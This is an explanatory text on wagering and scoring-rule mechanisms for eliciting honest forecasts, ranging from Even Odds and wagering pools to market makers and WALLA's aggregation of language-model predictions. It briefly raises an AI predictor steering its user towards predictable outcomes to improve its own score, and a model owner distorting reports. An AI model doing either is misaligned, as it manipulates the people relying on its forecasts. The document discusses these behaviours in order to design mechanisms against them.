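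Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, proposes the same difference payment for training AI systems to make predictions. A system rewarded only for its own score could gain by steering its user towards actions with predictable results. Under the difference payment, that gain disappears if a rival's score rises by the same amount.

### Deriving the Even Odds rule

In *Even Odds*, Garrabrant derived the Brier bet not from a scoring rule but by requiring that both agents have the same subjective gain and that neither can raise its gain by lying. Equal gains put the price at the arithmetic mean of their probabilities, so only the size of the pot remains to be determined.

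Suppose B reports Q and A, whose credence is P, reports r. If T(r) is the pot, A's subjective gain is

(P − (r + Q)/2) × T(r)

For an honest report to be best, the derivative must be zero at r = P:

(P − Q)/2 × T′(P) = T(P)/2

This means that T′(P)/T(P) = 1/(P − Q), so the pot is proportional to the gap between the credences. The same argument applies to B's report, so the constant of proportionality must be the same for every pair of credences. The pot is largest when the reports are 1 and 0, in which case each agent stakes half of it. If neither will stake more than d, then

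T = 2d(P − Q)

A stakes d(P² − Q²)

B stakes d((1 − Q)² − (1 − P)²)

Each agent expects, by its own beliefs, to gain d(P − Q)². For A and B, with a maximum stake of 100, this is 100 × 0.4² = 16.

The table shows A's expected gain, calculated from its real credence, for various reports A could make if B honestly reports 0.4. In the last column, the price is the same but both agents stake as much of their 100 as that price allows.

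| A reports | Price | A stakes | B stakes | A's gain under Even Odds | A's gain with full stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.65 | 65 | 35 | 15 | 23.1 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 48 | 32 | 16 | 33.3 |
| 0.70 | 0.55 | 33 | 27 | 15 | 45.5 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 20 | 20 | 12 | 60.0 |
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 9 | 11 | 7 | 63.6 |

A lower report always improves A's price. Under Even Odds, it also shrinks the pot, and A loses more from the smaller pot than it gains from the better price.

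### A bet made of many small ones

The agents can build the same bet without any formula for the stakes. Suppose they list 100 prices from 0.005 to 0.995, spaced 0.01 apart, and agree to make a bet with a pot of 2 at every price between their reports. A and B then make 40 bets, at prices from 0.405 to 0.795. In total, A stakes 48 and B stakes 32, as under Even Odds.

This version makes it easier to see why A does not gain by lying. The price of each small bet is fixed in advance, so A's report determines only which bets it makes. If A reports 0.7, it misses ten bets at prices between 0.7 and 0.8 that it expected to profit from. If it reports 0.9, it adds ten bets at prices above 0.8 that it expects to lose money on. Either lie lowers A's expected profit by 1 unit, as in the table. The pot has to shrink as the two reports get closer because fewer prices lie between them.

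The agents could also make the pot larger at some prices than at others, for example at prices near 0.5. Honesty would still be best, because each price would be fixed in advance, but the two gains might no longer be equal.

### Why not use logarithmic scores?

The logarithmic score corresponds to a schedule where the pot at each price p is proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), which grows without limit as p approaches 0 or 1. If each point of the score is worth 50, A stakes 54.9 against B's 34.7, the same stakes as in the Nash deal between exponential-utility agents with a tolerance of 100. Risk-neutral agents do best in expectation by reporting their true beliefs, but their gains are unequal, since A expects 16.7 and B expects 19.1.

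Other proper scoring rules have this fault too. *The only symmetric inaccuracy measure is the Brier score* (2020) adapts a proof by Selten to show that, under standard conditions, only the Brier score is symmetric, meaning that two agents would each expect to lose the same amount of accuracy by adopting the other's credences. In a bet that pays the difference in their scores, that expected loss equals what each agent expects to gain from the bet.

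A more serious drawback is that the possible loss has no limit. If A reported 0.999, it would have to stake 320 against B's 46, and a report of 1 would require an infinite stake. The agents could agree to report nothing below 0.01 or above 0.99, but to keep every possible loss within 100 they would have to cut the value of a point to about 22. A would then expect to gain 7.3 and B 8.3, about half of what Even Odds gives them. Witkowski and colleagues use only bounded rules for their competitions, which excludes the logarithmic score.

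The logarithmic rule has the advantage of penalizing false certainty more heavily than Even Odds does. A commenter on *Even Odds* complained that its rule does little to discourage someone from claiming 99.999 percent when 99 would be more accurate. An agent that believes 0.99 and reports 0.99999 lowers its expected gain by only 0.01 under Even Odds with a maximum stake of 100, but by 3.0 under the logarithmic rule with a point worth 50. Even Odds therefore gives agents little reason to be careful in bets about rare disasters, where the difference between one chance in a hundred and one in a hundred thousand matters a great deal.

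### What honesty costs

Under Even Odds, A keeps 52 of its 100 units out of the bet and B keeps 68. In an honest full-stake bet at the same price, each would have expected to gain 33.3 instead of 16. The shortfall is proportionally greater when the agents nearly agree. With credences of 0.6 and 0.5, each agent expects to gain 1 under Even Odds and 9.1 from a full-stake bet. The impossibility result of Freeman and colleagues means that no other formula can remove the shortfall entirely.

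Agents can recover some of it by accepting a weaker form of honesty. Eliaz and Spiegler (2007), in *A Mechanism-Design Approach to Speculative Trade*, study two parties who don't know each other's credences but know how likely each possible credence is. The parties bet on what one of them will later do, so the stakes cannot exceed what that person would lose by acting differently just to win the bet. If this limit is the same in both directions, a sealed-bid auction always produces the largest bet allowed. The higher bidder receives a fixed prize from the other if the event they bet on happens, and the two share the winning bid equally.

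Suppose the prize is 100 and each agent thinks the other's credence is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. In equilibrium, each bids four-thirds of what the prize is worth to it. A bids 106.7, which is more than the prize, because the loser of the auction must pay the prize rather than receive it. B bids 53.3. A wins and pays B half its bid, so it stakes 53.3 to win 46.7. A expects to gain 26.7 and B 13.3, a total of 40 compared with 32 under Even Odds.

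When the credences are more than 0.5 apart, Even Odds gives the larger total because its pot can grow to 200. The auction also requires each agent to guess the range of credences the other might have and work out its best bid. Under Even Odds, a risk-neutral agent can report its credence without thinking about the other agent.

### Agents who dislike risk

The proof that honest forecasts are optimal assumed that agents care only about expected money. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) gives an example where this assumption fails. An analyst believes that a project has a 75 percent chance of success and will receive 100 times the Brier score of her forecast. An honest forecast pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, for an average of 81.25. A forecast of 50 percent pays 75 in either case. If she dislikes risk enough, she will forecast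 50 percent to get the certain 75.

Two agents who report the same probability have no bet, so cautious agents shade their reports towards each other to reduce their risk. Suppose A and B are exponential-utility agents with a risk tolerance of 100 and B is honest. A's best report is then 0.69. Compared with honest reporting by A, this raises the bet's certainty equivalent for A from 10.1 to 11.8 and lowers it for B from 8.1 to 4.3. A Kelly bettor with 100 units would also report 0.69. The problem mostly disappears when the stakes are small. With a maximum stake of 10 instead of 100, the exponential-utility agent would report 0.79. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* avoids the problem by assuming that its language-model agents are risk-neutral on every question.

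A payer who knows an agent's utility function can restore the agent's incentive to report honestly by choosing payments whose utility, rather than money value, follows a proper scoring rule. Liu and Saona work this out for exponential utility when an outside principal pays the agent. The method is hard to apply to a bet between A and B, because changing what A receives also changes what B pays, which affects B's incentives.

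When the agents' risk aversion is unknown, a scoring rule with fixed payments can reveal very little about their beliefs. Liu and Saona prove that if such a rule keeps exponential-utility agents honest at every level of risk aversion, it can only distinguish credences above one half from those below it, apart from reports of complete certainty.

A lottery gets around this limit. Witkowski and colleagues award a single prize at random, with probabilities that depend on the forecasters' scores. For two agents, A's chance of winning is one half plus half the difference between its Brier score and B's. A's chance is 66 percent if the event happens and 26 percent if it does not, and each agent puts its own overall chance at 58 percent, based on its own credence. Because an agent can only win or lose, any agent that prefers winning will report whatever gives it the best chance, however much it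 dislikes risk. But the draw adds risk. If A and B had to put up 50 each for a prize of 100, a Kelly bettor with 100 units would refuse, since a 58 percent chance does not justify staking half its wealth.

### Ways around the rule

Even Odds rewards honest reports only if the agents keep to the stakes it sets. *Cheating at Bets with the Even Odds Algorithm* explains how a dishonest bettor can get around them. Suppose Artem and Baani, from the earlier rain example, use Even Odds with the same credences of 80 and 60 percent and the same $10 maximum. If both are honest, Artem stakes $2.80 against Baani's $1.20 and expects to gain 40 cents. If he claims 65 percent, he stakes about 63 cents against her 38 and expects to gain only 18 cents. He then says the amounts are ridiculously small and suggests multiplying them by ten. If Baani agrees, his expected gain rises to $1.75. If they multiply the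 stakes by only about 4.5, he risks the same $2.80 as in the honest bet but expects to gain 78 cents instead of 40.

Baani has little reason to be suspicious, because a larger bet at the same odds also looks better to her. The trick works even if Artem has only a rough idea of her credence. The post recommends fixing the maximum before anyone mentions a probability and then refusing to change the stakes. It also suggests using the same maximum for every bet, about four times the amount one usually wants to win or lose. Under Even Odds, the average of the two stakes equals the maximum multiplied by the difference between the two credences, so a factor of four suits people who typically disagree by about 25 percentage points.

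Wei Dai raised a related problem in the discussion of *Even Odds*. After the first bet, both agents still have money and still disagree, so they can bet again. A and B could stake their remaining funds at the same price, 52 against 34.7, and each would expect to gain another 17.3. But if A foresees this, it will treat the two bets as one full-stake bet at the average of the reports, and its best first report drops to just above 0.4. A promise not to bet again is hard to rely on because both agents would like to break it. Wei Dai suggested making the cost of honesty explicit, for instance by having a third party charge a fee that depends on the stated probabilities. An escrow service could hold each agent's full 100 until the outcome is known, though this would not stop an agent with money elsewhere from betting again.

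Bettors can also manipulate the maximum stake. An agent with a credence of 0.8 can never lose more than 64 percent of the stated maximum by betting on the event, even if the other side reports zero. If that agent has 100 units, it can therefore safely claim a maximum of 156. One participant in the discussion recommended using the lower of the two stated maximums and requiring both bettors to have that much money. A bettor might also hint that the two credences are close, so that the other agrees to a high maximum, believing that little of it will be at risk.

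### Complaints about small bets

A commenter who adopted the Even Odds rule for a betting thread reported that two prominent users would not use it again because their bet was much smaller than they expected. In the post's example, two people with $25 each and credences of 99 and 67 percent stake only $13.28 and $2.72.

The commenter responded by redefining the maximum as the most a person could lose, given their report, if the other side took the opposite extreme. With a report of 0.8 and a maximum of 100, A's scale d would be 156 instead of 100. This makes the bets larger, but honesty is no longer best because the scale depends on the report. If the agents use the smaller of their two scales, honest reports give A and B an expected gain of 25 each. If A reports 0.6 instead, d rises to 278, each side stakes 55.6, and A's expected gain rises to 33.3 while B's falls to 11.1. The standing maximum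 of four times the usual stake also makes bets larger, and it keeps the rule truthful for risk-neutral agents because nobody's report affects it. The agents must then be able to pay the full maximum, which they would lose only if they were certain of the wrong outcome and the other side was certain of the right one.

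## Wagering pools and markets for many agents

When several agents disagree about an event, each pair could make its own scoring-rule bet, but an agent with many opponents might end up owing more than it has. A wagering pool avoids this because each agent gives the operator a wager along with its credence, and can never lose more than that wager.

### Weighted-score wagering

Lambert, Langford and colleagues, in *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting*, proposed paying each agent according to how far its score exceeds the average. If agent i wagers wᵢ and its report earns a score sᵢ between 0 and 1 under a proper scoring rule, its net payment is

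wᵢ × (sᵢ − S)

where S is the average of everyone's scores, weighted by wager. The payments sum to zero. No agent can lose more than its wager, because two scores never differ by more than 1.

Suppose A and B wager 100 each and the operator uses the Brier score. A wins 16 if the event happens and loses 24 if it does not. This is the Even Odds bet at half the size, and each agent expects to gain 8. A larger pool is a collection of such bets. As Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2014), in *An axiomatic characterization of wagering mechanisms*, point out, the formula amounts to a separate transfer between every pair of agents. If W is the total wagered, agent j pays agent i

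(wᵢ × wⱼ / W) × (sᵢ − sⱼ)

Cummings, Pennock and Vaughan (2016), in *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets*, list five conditions that only weighted-score rules satisfy together, at least among rules that don't use chance:

- The payments always sum to zero.
- The payments do not depend on who the agents are.
- An honest report is strictly better than any other.
- If an agent changes its report in a way that raises its own expected payment, nobody else's expected payment rises. This condition is called normality.
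- Agents with the same report can merge, split or swap their wagers without changing anyone else's payment or their own total.

The conditions fix everything except the scoring rule. When wagers are equal, the first four require each agent's payment to be its own score minus the average of the others' scores, apart from a scaling factor. The last condition extends this to unequal wagers, since an agent that wagers 300 must receive the same total payment as three agents that make the same report and wager 100 each. The conditions also ensure that an honest agent never expects to lose and that a larger wager increases any gain it expects.

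Lambert and colleagues also require an agent's expected payment to rise whenever its report moves closer to the true probability, and to fall whenever another agent's report does. They measure closeness by absolute difference, so a report that is 0.1 too high must lower the agent's expected payment by the same amount as one that is 0.1 too low. This requirement singles out the Brier score, which has this symmetry, unlike the logarithmic score.

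All these results assume that agents do not revise their beliefs after seeing what the others do. This matters because the size of A's bet depends on the other agents' wagers, which may carry information about the event. Suppose A has noticed that B wagers 100 on events that turn out to happen and only 50 on events that don't. A's own wager is 100, so its bet with B is one and a half times as large if the event happens. A's score counts for more in that case, so A does best to report 0.86 instead of its actual belief, 0.8. With nine opponents like B, A's best report is 0.81. Lambert and colleagues show that this distortion disappears as each agent's share of the pool becomes small.

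More elaborate pools can have the same problem even when the wagers are fixed. Witkowski and colleagues analyse a variant for four forecasters in which the reports of two of them set the stakes between the other two. One forecaster has a private signal that is right 80 percent of the time, and the other three have signals that are right 70 percent of the time. Those three tend to report higher probabilities when the event is going to happen, which raises the stakes in those cases. If the best-informed forecaster believes the probability is 0.8, it gains by reporting 0.843. An operator can prevent this by fixing both the wagers and the scoring rule in advance.

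### A sure profit from the middle

If a third agent, C, joins the pool with 100 units and a credence of 0.6, it bets against the event with A at a price of 0.7 and on the event with B at a price of 0.5. Each bet has a pot of 13.3. C is in effect buying at 0.5 and selling at 0.7, so it makes 2.7 whether or not the event happens.

C does not need an opinion to do this. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) notes that an agent can profit without risk from a weighted-score pool by reporting an aggregate of the others' reports. Under the Brier score, reporting their average beats their average score by the variance of their reports, which is 0.04 for A and B. Any report between 0.553 and 0.632 guarantees C a profit, but C does need to know roughly what the others will report.

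The no-arbitrage rule, which Chen, Devanur, Pennock and Vaughan proposed in 2014, changes what each agent has to beat. Freeman, Pennock and Vaughan, in *An Equivalence Between Wagering and Fair-Division Mechanisms*, give its formula. If W₋ᵢ is the total of the other agents' wagers, agent i receives

(wᵢ × W₋ᵢ / W) × (sᵢ − the score of the others' average report)

An agent that copies the average now scores exactly what it is measured against and earns nothing. The table compares the two rules.

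| | Weighted scores: event happens | Weighted scores: it does not | No-arbitrage: event happens | No-arbitrage: it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.8) | +14.7 | −25.3 | +14 | −26 |
| B (0.4) | −17.3 | +22.7 | −18 | +22 |
| C (0.6) | +2.7 | +2.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Operator | 0 | 0 | +4 | +4 |

The operator collects the sure profit that C would have made, plus 0.7 from each of the others. Honest reports are still best, because an agent's report does not affect the average it competes against.

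The no-arbitrage rule sacrifices normality, which leads to odd results. If B adopted C's view and reported 0.6, the average of A's and B's reports would move from 0.6 to 0.7. C would consider B a stronger competitor than before, yet C's expected gain would rise from 0 to 0.7. Under weighted scores, it would fall from 2.7 to 1.3.

The rule can also cause envy. In an example from Freeman and colleagues, three bettors wager 1 each and report probabilities of 0, 0.9 and 1. The bettor at 0.9 expects to gain 0.107, but by its own credence the payments to the bettor at 1 are worth 0.128. Each bettor competes against the average of the others' reports, which is 0.45 for the bettor at 1 and 0.5 for the bettor at 0.9, and the bettor at 0.9 expects 0.5 to be harder to beat. A weighted-score pool never causes envy when wagers are equal, because everyone competes against the same average score and each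 agent expects its own report to score best.

With only two agents, the two rules are identical. Sure profits arise only when an agent can stand between two others.

### Pari-mutuel consensus

Under both rules, agents put little of their money at risk. A wagers 100 and cannot lose more than 26. By contrast, bettors risk their whole stake in pari-mutuel betting, the racetrack system that Joseph Oller invented in 1867. The winners divide the losers' money in proportion to their own stakes. The odds depend on how much money is on each side, so a bettor's best choice depends on everyone else's.

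Freeman and Pennock (2018), in *An Axiomatic View of the Parimutuel Consensus Wagering Mechanism*, describe their rule as pari-mutuel betting by proxy. Each agent tells its proxy its credence, and the proxy keeps moving the agent's money to whichever side offers the better expected return at the current odds. The betting reaches consensus when no proxy can improve its agent's expected return by moving money. Eisenberg and Gale worked out in 1959 where this point lies.

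At that point, agents with credences above the price p have all their money on the event and agents with credences below p have all theirs against it. The two sides must buy the same number of tickets, so

(money on the event) / p = (money against it) / (1 − p)

For A and B this gives 100/p = 100/(1 − p), so the price is 0.5 and they bet 100 against 100. By their own credences, A expects to gain 60 and B expects to gain 20. If C joins, the price rises to 0.6, which equals C's credence. An agent whose credence equals the price may bet only part of its money, so C puts 50 on the event to balance the two sides, and expects to gain nothing.

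The price can fail to reflect much of what the agents believe. With only A and B in the pool, it stays at 0.5 whether A's credence is 0.51 or 0.99. Eisenberg and Gale themselves saw it as a flaw that some bettors sometimes have no effect on the odds.

The even-money bet also solves a bargaining problem. Suppose A and B pool their 200 units and divide two claims, one that pays 200 if the event happens and one that pays 200 if it doesn't. The bargaining rule is to choose the division that maximizes the product of their expected holdings. If A takes the first claim and B takes the second, A expects to hold 160 and B expects to hold 120, for a product of 19,200. No other division gives a larger product. With unequal wagers, the rule raises each agent's expected holding to the power of its wager before multiplying.

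Nash's rule also maximises a product, but it measures each agent's gain from the 100 it would keep without a deal. This is why it led to stakes of 100 and 87.5, with gains of 50 and 25. The pari-mutuel rule measures from zero, as though an agent that refused to bet would lose its wager. A gain of 20 then counts only as a rise from 100 to 120, so the rule gives less weight to protecting B's smaller gain.

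The bet is efficient and budget-balanced, and neither agent expects to lose or prefers the other's side. But it isn't truthful, because A can gain by misreporting its belief. If A reports slightly more than 0.4, the price falls to about 0.4. A then stakes 66.7 against B's 100 and expects to gain almost 66.7 instead of 60, while B expects to gain almost nothing.

Opportunities to gain by misreporting nearly vanish in a large pool. Freeman and Pennock tested the rule on forecasts from ProbabilitySports, an online contest about American football, with between 64 and 1,574 people forecasting each match. The contestants had not bet money, so the researchers assigned them wagers. When all the wagers were equal, nobody could gain by misreporting. When a fifth of the bettors held about four-fifths of the money, 0.07 percent could, mostly large bettors, who can move the price. Freeman and Pennock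 also prove that honesty becomes optimal on average as the number of agents grows. Both results depend on having many agents, so they are of little help to A and B.

### The double clinching auction

Freeman, Pennock and Vaughan designed the double clinching auction to put more money at risk than weighted scores do while still giving bettors a reason to report their beliefs honestly. The operator sells two kinds of ticket, one that pays 1 if the event happens and one that pays 1 if it does not. A pair of opposite tickets always pays 1, so an operator that sells equal numbers of each knows what it will owe.

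The auction first sets how many tickets to sell and then sells both kinds at rising prices. At each price, an agent wants as many tickets as its remaining budget will buy, and it drops out once the price passes its credence. Whenever the other agents together want fewer tickets than are left, the agent is sure to get the difference and buys those tickets at the current price, which auction theorists call clinching.

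An agent's rivals therefore determine what it pays for the tickets it clinches, while its own report mainly determines when it stops buying. If it dropped out early, it would miss tickets it considers cheap, and if it stayed in too long, it could end up with tickets it considers overpriced. The operator never loses money, and no honest agent expects to.

The auction works only for events with two outcomes, and it is truthful only in the weak sense. It can also treat agents with different budgets unequally. In an example from Freeman and colleagues, two agents both have a credence of 0.81 and wager 2 and 1. The first gets 2.66 tickets and the second gets 1.25, less than half as many. The auction also relies on competition, and Chen and colleagues report that when few agents take part, it too leaves most of their money safe.

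### Why no rule passes every test

Of these rules, the pari-mutuel rule is not truthful, and the others are not efficient. Freeman, Pennock and Vaughan's impossibility result shows that, without chance or outside money, no rule can be truthful, efficient and acceptable to every participant.

For example, suppose agents A and B almost agree, with credences of 0.51 and 0.49, and each has 100 units. An efficient bet must risk nearly all their money, because otherwise they would want to bet again with what was left. The pot is therefore about 200, and the total expected gain is 0.02 × 200 = 4.

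Suppose A's credence starts just above B's and rises gradually to 0.51. At the start, the rule must not make A expect a loss. After each small rise, A could repeat its previous report and get the same bet, which it now values more by the rise in credence times the pot. To keep A honest, the rule must give it at least as much for reporting the truth. These increases add up to 0.02 × 200, so A must expect to gain about 4 by the time its credence reaches 0.51. The same reasoning applies to B as its credence falls from just below A's. The rule must therefore provide expected gains of about 8 from a bet that creates only 4, and someone else must pay the rest.

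Even Odds and weighted scores avoid the problem by shrinking the pot to zero as the agents' credences converge. Each agent's increases then add up to exactly half of the total gain. Myerson and Satterthwaite found the same problem in bilateral trade, where honesty required giving each side the whole gain.

Chen and colleagues get around the theorem with a lottery. The operator works out what each agent would receive from a weighted-score pool, then gives it that share of the tickets in a draw for the entire pool. Under weighted scores, A would receive 116 of the 200 units if the event happened and 76 if it did not. In the lottery, A has a 58 percent chance of winning all 200 units if the event happens and a 38 percent chance if it does not. Its expected payout is the same, so honest reporting is still best. Since either agent might lose everything, neither has any safe money left for a side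 bet, and the rule counts as efficient.

This is efficiency in a rather formal sense. A and B still expect to gain only 8 each, or 16 in total, whereas their total expected gain from the even-money bet is 80. The lottery adds risk without adding to anyone's expected gain, and every agent but one loses its whole wager. Chen and colleagues suggest running the lottery only some of the time and using ordinary weighted scores otherwise.

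They also propose a version with less extreme payments. The operator scores each agent against a copy of the outcome that is deliberately wrong some of the time, then adjusts the scores so that the errors cancel out on average. This adjustment magnifies the payments, so the operator can increase the stakes by raising the error rate, up to the point where an agent could lose its full wager. If the operator pairs the agents at random and applies this method to each pair, the rule passes all four tests.

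### Betting as a way of dividing goods

Freeman and colleagues prove that every wagering rule whose operator never loses money is also a rule for dividing goods, and vice versa. The pari-mutuel rule, under which A and B divided claims to the pool, is one example. Each good is a claim to the whole pool if a particular outcome occurs. An agent's credence in that outcome is the value it places on the good, and its wager is the size of its entitlement.

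The tests for betting rules correspond to tests for rules that divide goods. For truthful rules, bettors never expect to lose exactly when the corresponding division gives everyone at least a fair share of the goods by their own valuation. A betting rule that is efficient and leaves no surplus for the operator corresponds to a division in which nobody could be made better off without making somebody else worse off.

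Wagering and the division of goods could therefore borrow rules from each other. Weighted-score wagering became the first method of dividing goods in which agents do strictly best by being honest, and it also leaves no agent envying another's share. A method of dividing goods in which agents take turns, in random order, choosing their favourites became a betting rule that only needs agents to rank the outcomes by likelihood. This could suit an agent that can rank five suppliers by how likely each is to deliver first but has no reliable probabilities.

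Another method, strong demand matching, searches for the lowest prices at which every agent can spend its entire budget on a single good that it likes best. As a betting rule, it is truthful and efficient, and its operator never loses money. The impossibility result therefore implies that some agents will sometimes expect to lose by taking part.

Freeman and colleagues compared the truthful rules on the ProbabilitySports forecasts for 1,643 National Football League matches from 2000 to 2004, giving every forecaster the same wager. The last column of the table shows what forecasters expected to get back, by their own credences, for each unit wagered. The pari-mutuel rule isn't truthful, so it was not in the comparison.

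| Rule | Truthful | Efficient | Acceptable to all | Free of envy | Value per unit wagered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted scores | Strictly | No | Yes | Yes | 1.09 |
| No-arbitrage | Strictly | No | Yes | No | 1.05 |
| Double clinching auction | Weakly | No | Yes | With equal wagers | 1.33 |
| Strong demand matching | Weakly | Yes | No | Yes | 1.33 |
| Pari-mutuel consensus | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |

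Bettors expected a profit of 33 percent in the auction, 9 percent under weighted scores and 5 percent under the no-arbitrage rule, whose operator kept nearly 5 percent of the tickets. Strong demand matching left about 4 percent of agents expecting a loss, but those agents expected to get back 99.9 percent of their wagers, so in practice it comes close to passing every test. In smaller pools of 5 to 50 bettors with unequal wagers, strong demand matching clearly outperformed the auction.

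A less successful borrowed rule gives each agent only a fraction of its pari-mutuel bet, with a smaller fraction for agents whose presence harms the others more. It is truthful and efficient, but it returned just 0.49 per unit wagered, and almost every agent expected to lose.

### Markets with an automated dealer

Agents in a pool all report at once, while agents in a market can trade one after another as news arrives. But a trader in a market may find nobody to take the other side. Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule solves this by using a program as the market maker. The program trades tickets that pay 1 if the event happens.

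The program keeps track of q, the number of tickets it has sold minus the number it has bought. Cummings and colleagues give its cost function, which for a starting price of 0.5 is

C(q) = b × ln(1 + exp(q/b))

A trader who moves the total from q to q′ pays C(q′) − C(q). The price at any moment is the cost of the next tiny fraction of a ticket, relative to its size:

p = exp(q/b) / (1 + exp(q/b))

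The operator chooses b, which controls how many tickets it takes to move the price. Suppose b is 50 and A trades first. A buys until the price reaches its credence of 0.8, which takes 69.3 tickets and costs 45.8. A makes 23.5 if the event happens and loses 45.8 if it does not.

B then arrives and thinks 0.8 is far too high. It sells 89.6 tickets for a total of 54.9, which lowers the price to 0.4. If the event does not happen, B keeps the 54.9. If it does, B must pay out 89.6, for a net loss of 34.7.

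| | Event happens | Event does not happen | Subjective gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A moves the price from 0.5 to 0.8 | +23.5 | −45.8 | 9.6 |
| B moves the price from 0.8 to 0.4 | −34.7 | +54.9 | 19.1 |
| Operator | +11.2 | −9.1 | – |

In markets of this type, as *An Axiomatic Study of Scoring Rule Markets* (2018) describes them, each trader receives the score of the price it leaves minus the score of the price it found. In this market, the score is b times the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. B's trade is the same as the two-party logarithmic bet with A at 50 per point, except that B's opponent is the program.

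When the payments are added together, the intermediate prices cancel, so the operator pays for the improvement from the first price to the last. Its loss is greatest when the traders push the price all the way to the right answer, and it can't exceed b × ln 2, or 34.7 here. This subsidy makes sense for an operator that wants a forecast, but two agents who only want to bet with each other would have to find someone to pay it, or share the operator's gains and losses themselves.

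An agent that trades only once does best to move the price to its true credence, because it cannot change the price it starts from. But A and B would each prefer the other to trade first, because the first trade moves the price away from the second trader's credence. If B trades first, it moves the price from 0.5 to 0.4 and expects to gain only 1.0. A then moves the price to 0.8 and expects to gain 16.7, compared with 9.6 if it had traded first.

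Bluffing can be profitable only if an agent can trade more than once and others learn from the price. Suppose A starts by selling until the price is 0.3. By its own credence, it expects to lose 17.1 on this trade. If B takes the low price as evidence and pushes it down to 0.2, A can then buy until the price is 0.8 and expect to gain 41.6, for a net gain of 24.5. If B ignores the bluff and moves the price to 0.4 as before, A expects to gain only 16.7 on its second trade, which leaves it with a small expected loss overall. Lambert and colleagues cite delay and the spreading of false beliefs as weaknesses of markets compared with pools in which everyone reports once.

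A market also shows everyone what each trader did, and a company might not want to reveal its agent's doubts about a supplier. Cummings and colleagues tried to hide individual trades by adding random noise to the prices. They found that a market maker cannot do this and also limit its losses unless the privacy protection weakens quickly as the number of trades grows. They had more success with pools. Their private version of weighted-score wagering compares each agent's score with a deliberately noisy average. At one moderate level of protection, no agent's report can change the probability of any particular payment to the others by more than a factor of about 2.7, but expected gains fall to 63 percent of their usual size and the operator breaks even only on average.

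### Wagers that show how much a model knows

A weighted-score pool takes the wagers as given. If agents can choose their wagers, each should wager as much as possible when it expects to beat the average and nothing when it doesn't. The wagers then reveal very little about how good each agent expects its forecast to be. In July 2026, *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* introduced a family of rules called WALLA that makes wagers more informative. WALLA is meant for combining forecasts from language models with different owners, who may not want to disclose their models' inner workings or private data.

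Under WALLA, agent i receives

wᵢ × (sᵢ − b₋ᵢ − c × wᵢ)

where b₋ᵢ is a benchmark score that depends only on the other agents and c is a constant chosen by the operator. The last term is a charge that grows with the square of the wager. If the agent expects to beat the benchmark by an amount D, its expected payment is Dw − cw². This rises at first and then falls, with its peak at

w = D / (2c)

An agent that expects twice the advantage over the benchmark should therefore wager twice as much, and one that expects to do worse than the benchmark should wager nothing. The operator weights each forecast by its wager when averaging them, so an agent's influence on each question depends on the advantage it expects.

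Suppose c is 0.002 and A and B use the Brier score. Each expects to outscore the other by 0.16, so each wagers 40 and expects to gain 3.2. The combined forecast is 0.6. The operator collects 6.4 in charges.

Under WALLA, honest forecasts are best whatever the agents believe about each other, because only A's own wager affects the size of A's bet. In a weighted-score pool, B's wager affects it too, so A has a reason to misreport if B's wager carries information.

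The drawback is that one agent's gains no longer match another's losses. If B wagered only 10 and the event happened, A would win 9.6 while B lost 3.4, and the operator would have to pay the remaining 6.2. With scores between 0 and 1, the operator can lose at most 1/(4c) on a question, or 125 here, regardless of how many agents take part or how much they wager. Doubling c halves this limit, but it also halves the wagers.

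The benchmark has two versions, with the same strengths and weaknesses as the older pools. If the benchmark is the average of the others' scores, the rule satisfies normality but allows sure profits. For example, C could report 0.6, wager 10 and make 0.2 whatever happened. If the benchmark is the score of the others' average forecast, the rule prevents sure profits but does not satisfy normality.

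The paper tested WALLA with four fairly small models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, two of them specialised in medicine. The models' forecasts stayed fixed. A small added network took each model's internal state as input and learned from past payments how much to wager. It needed no information about the other models, because a model's own wager and payment are enough to calculate by how much it beat the benchmark.

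In one test, several copies of the same model answered medical research questions, and only one copy, chosen at random each time, saw the relevant abstract. With four copies, WALLA answered 87.0 percent of the questions correctly, while a plain average of the forecasts got 71.7 percent right. With eight copies, WALLA got 87.1 percent right, but the plain average fell to 67.2 percent because the informed copy's forecast was averaged with more uninformed ones.

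The next table gives the percentage of correct answers when the four different models worked together. The central system in the last column could read the internal states of all the models, which WALLA's operator cannot do.

| Test | Plain average | Best single model | WALLA | Central system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA (medical exams) | 76.5 | 79.8 | 81.2 | 82.7 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.2 | 87.2 | 86.8 | 87.1 |
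| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 87.4 | 90.4 | 89.9 | 90.4 |
| PubMedQA, with one relevant and one irrelevant abstract | 74.6 | – | 81.2 | 84.4 |

WALLA consistently beat the plain average and came close to the central system. On two of the tests, though, using the best model alone would have been slightly better. Correcting the models' over- or underconfidence beforehand helped most on the last test, where it raised WALLA's result to 87.2 percent.

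A set of artificial forecasting problems showed why a model's confidence is a poor guide to how much weight it deserves. The evidence in these problems often made the right forecast less certain, so the informed model was less confident than the others. With four models, weighting by confidence gave an error of 61, compared with 26 for the plain average and 2.2 for WALLA. WALLA's advantage shrank in larger groups. Its error rose to 12.6 with twelve models, perhaps because the small wagers of eleven uninformed models add up, while the central system's error was 1.8.

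These experiments test whether models can learn when to bet. The forecasts were fixed, so no model could misreport one, and the case for honest reporting rests on the proof alone. The proof does not cover a model whose owner also cares about the combined forecast, for example because a customer will act on it. Such an owner could still have a reason to distort the model's report.

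## Manipulation by means other than a false credence

Under a truthful rule, no agent can gain by misstating its credence while everything else stays the same. An agent may still gain by opening extra accounts, coordinating with other agents, causing the event it bet on, or choosing the wording that determines who wins. It can do most of these things while reporting its credence honestly.

### False identities

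One owner can easily run several agents or open several accounts, and a rule is sybil-proof if doing so makes no difference. Cummings and colleagues use the term for the condition on merging and splitting wagers described earlier. Weighted-score wagering meets this condition because each account counts in proportion to its wager. Extra accounts also don't help with a logarithmic market maker, which charges the same total for 50 tickets whether one account buys them or five do.

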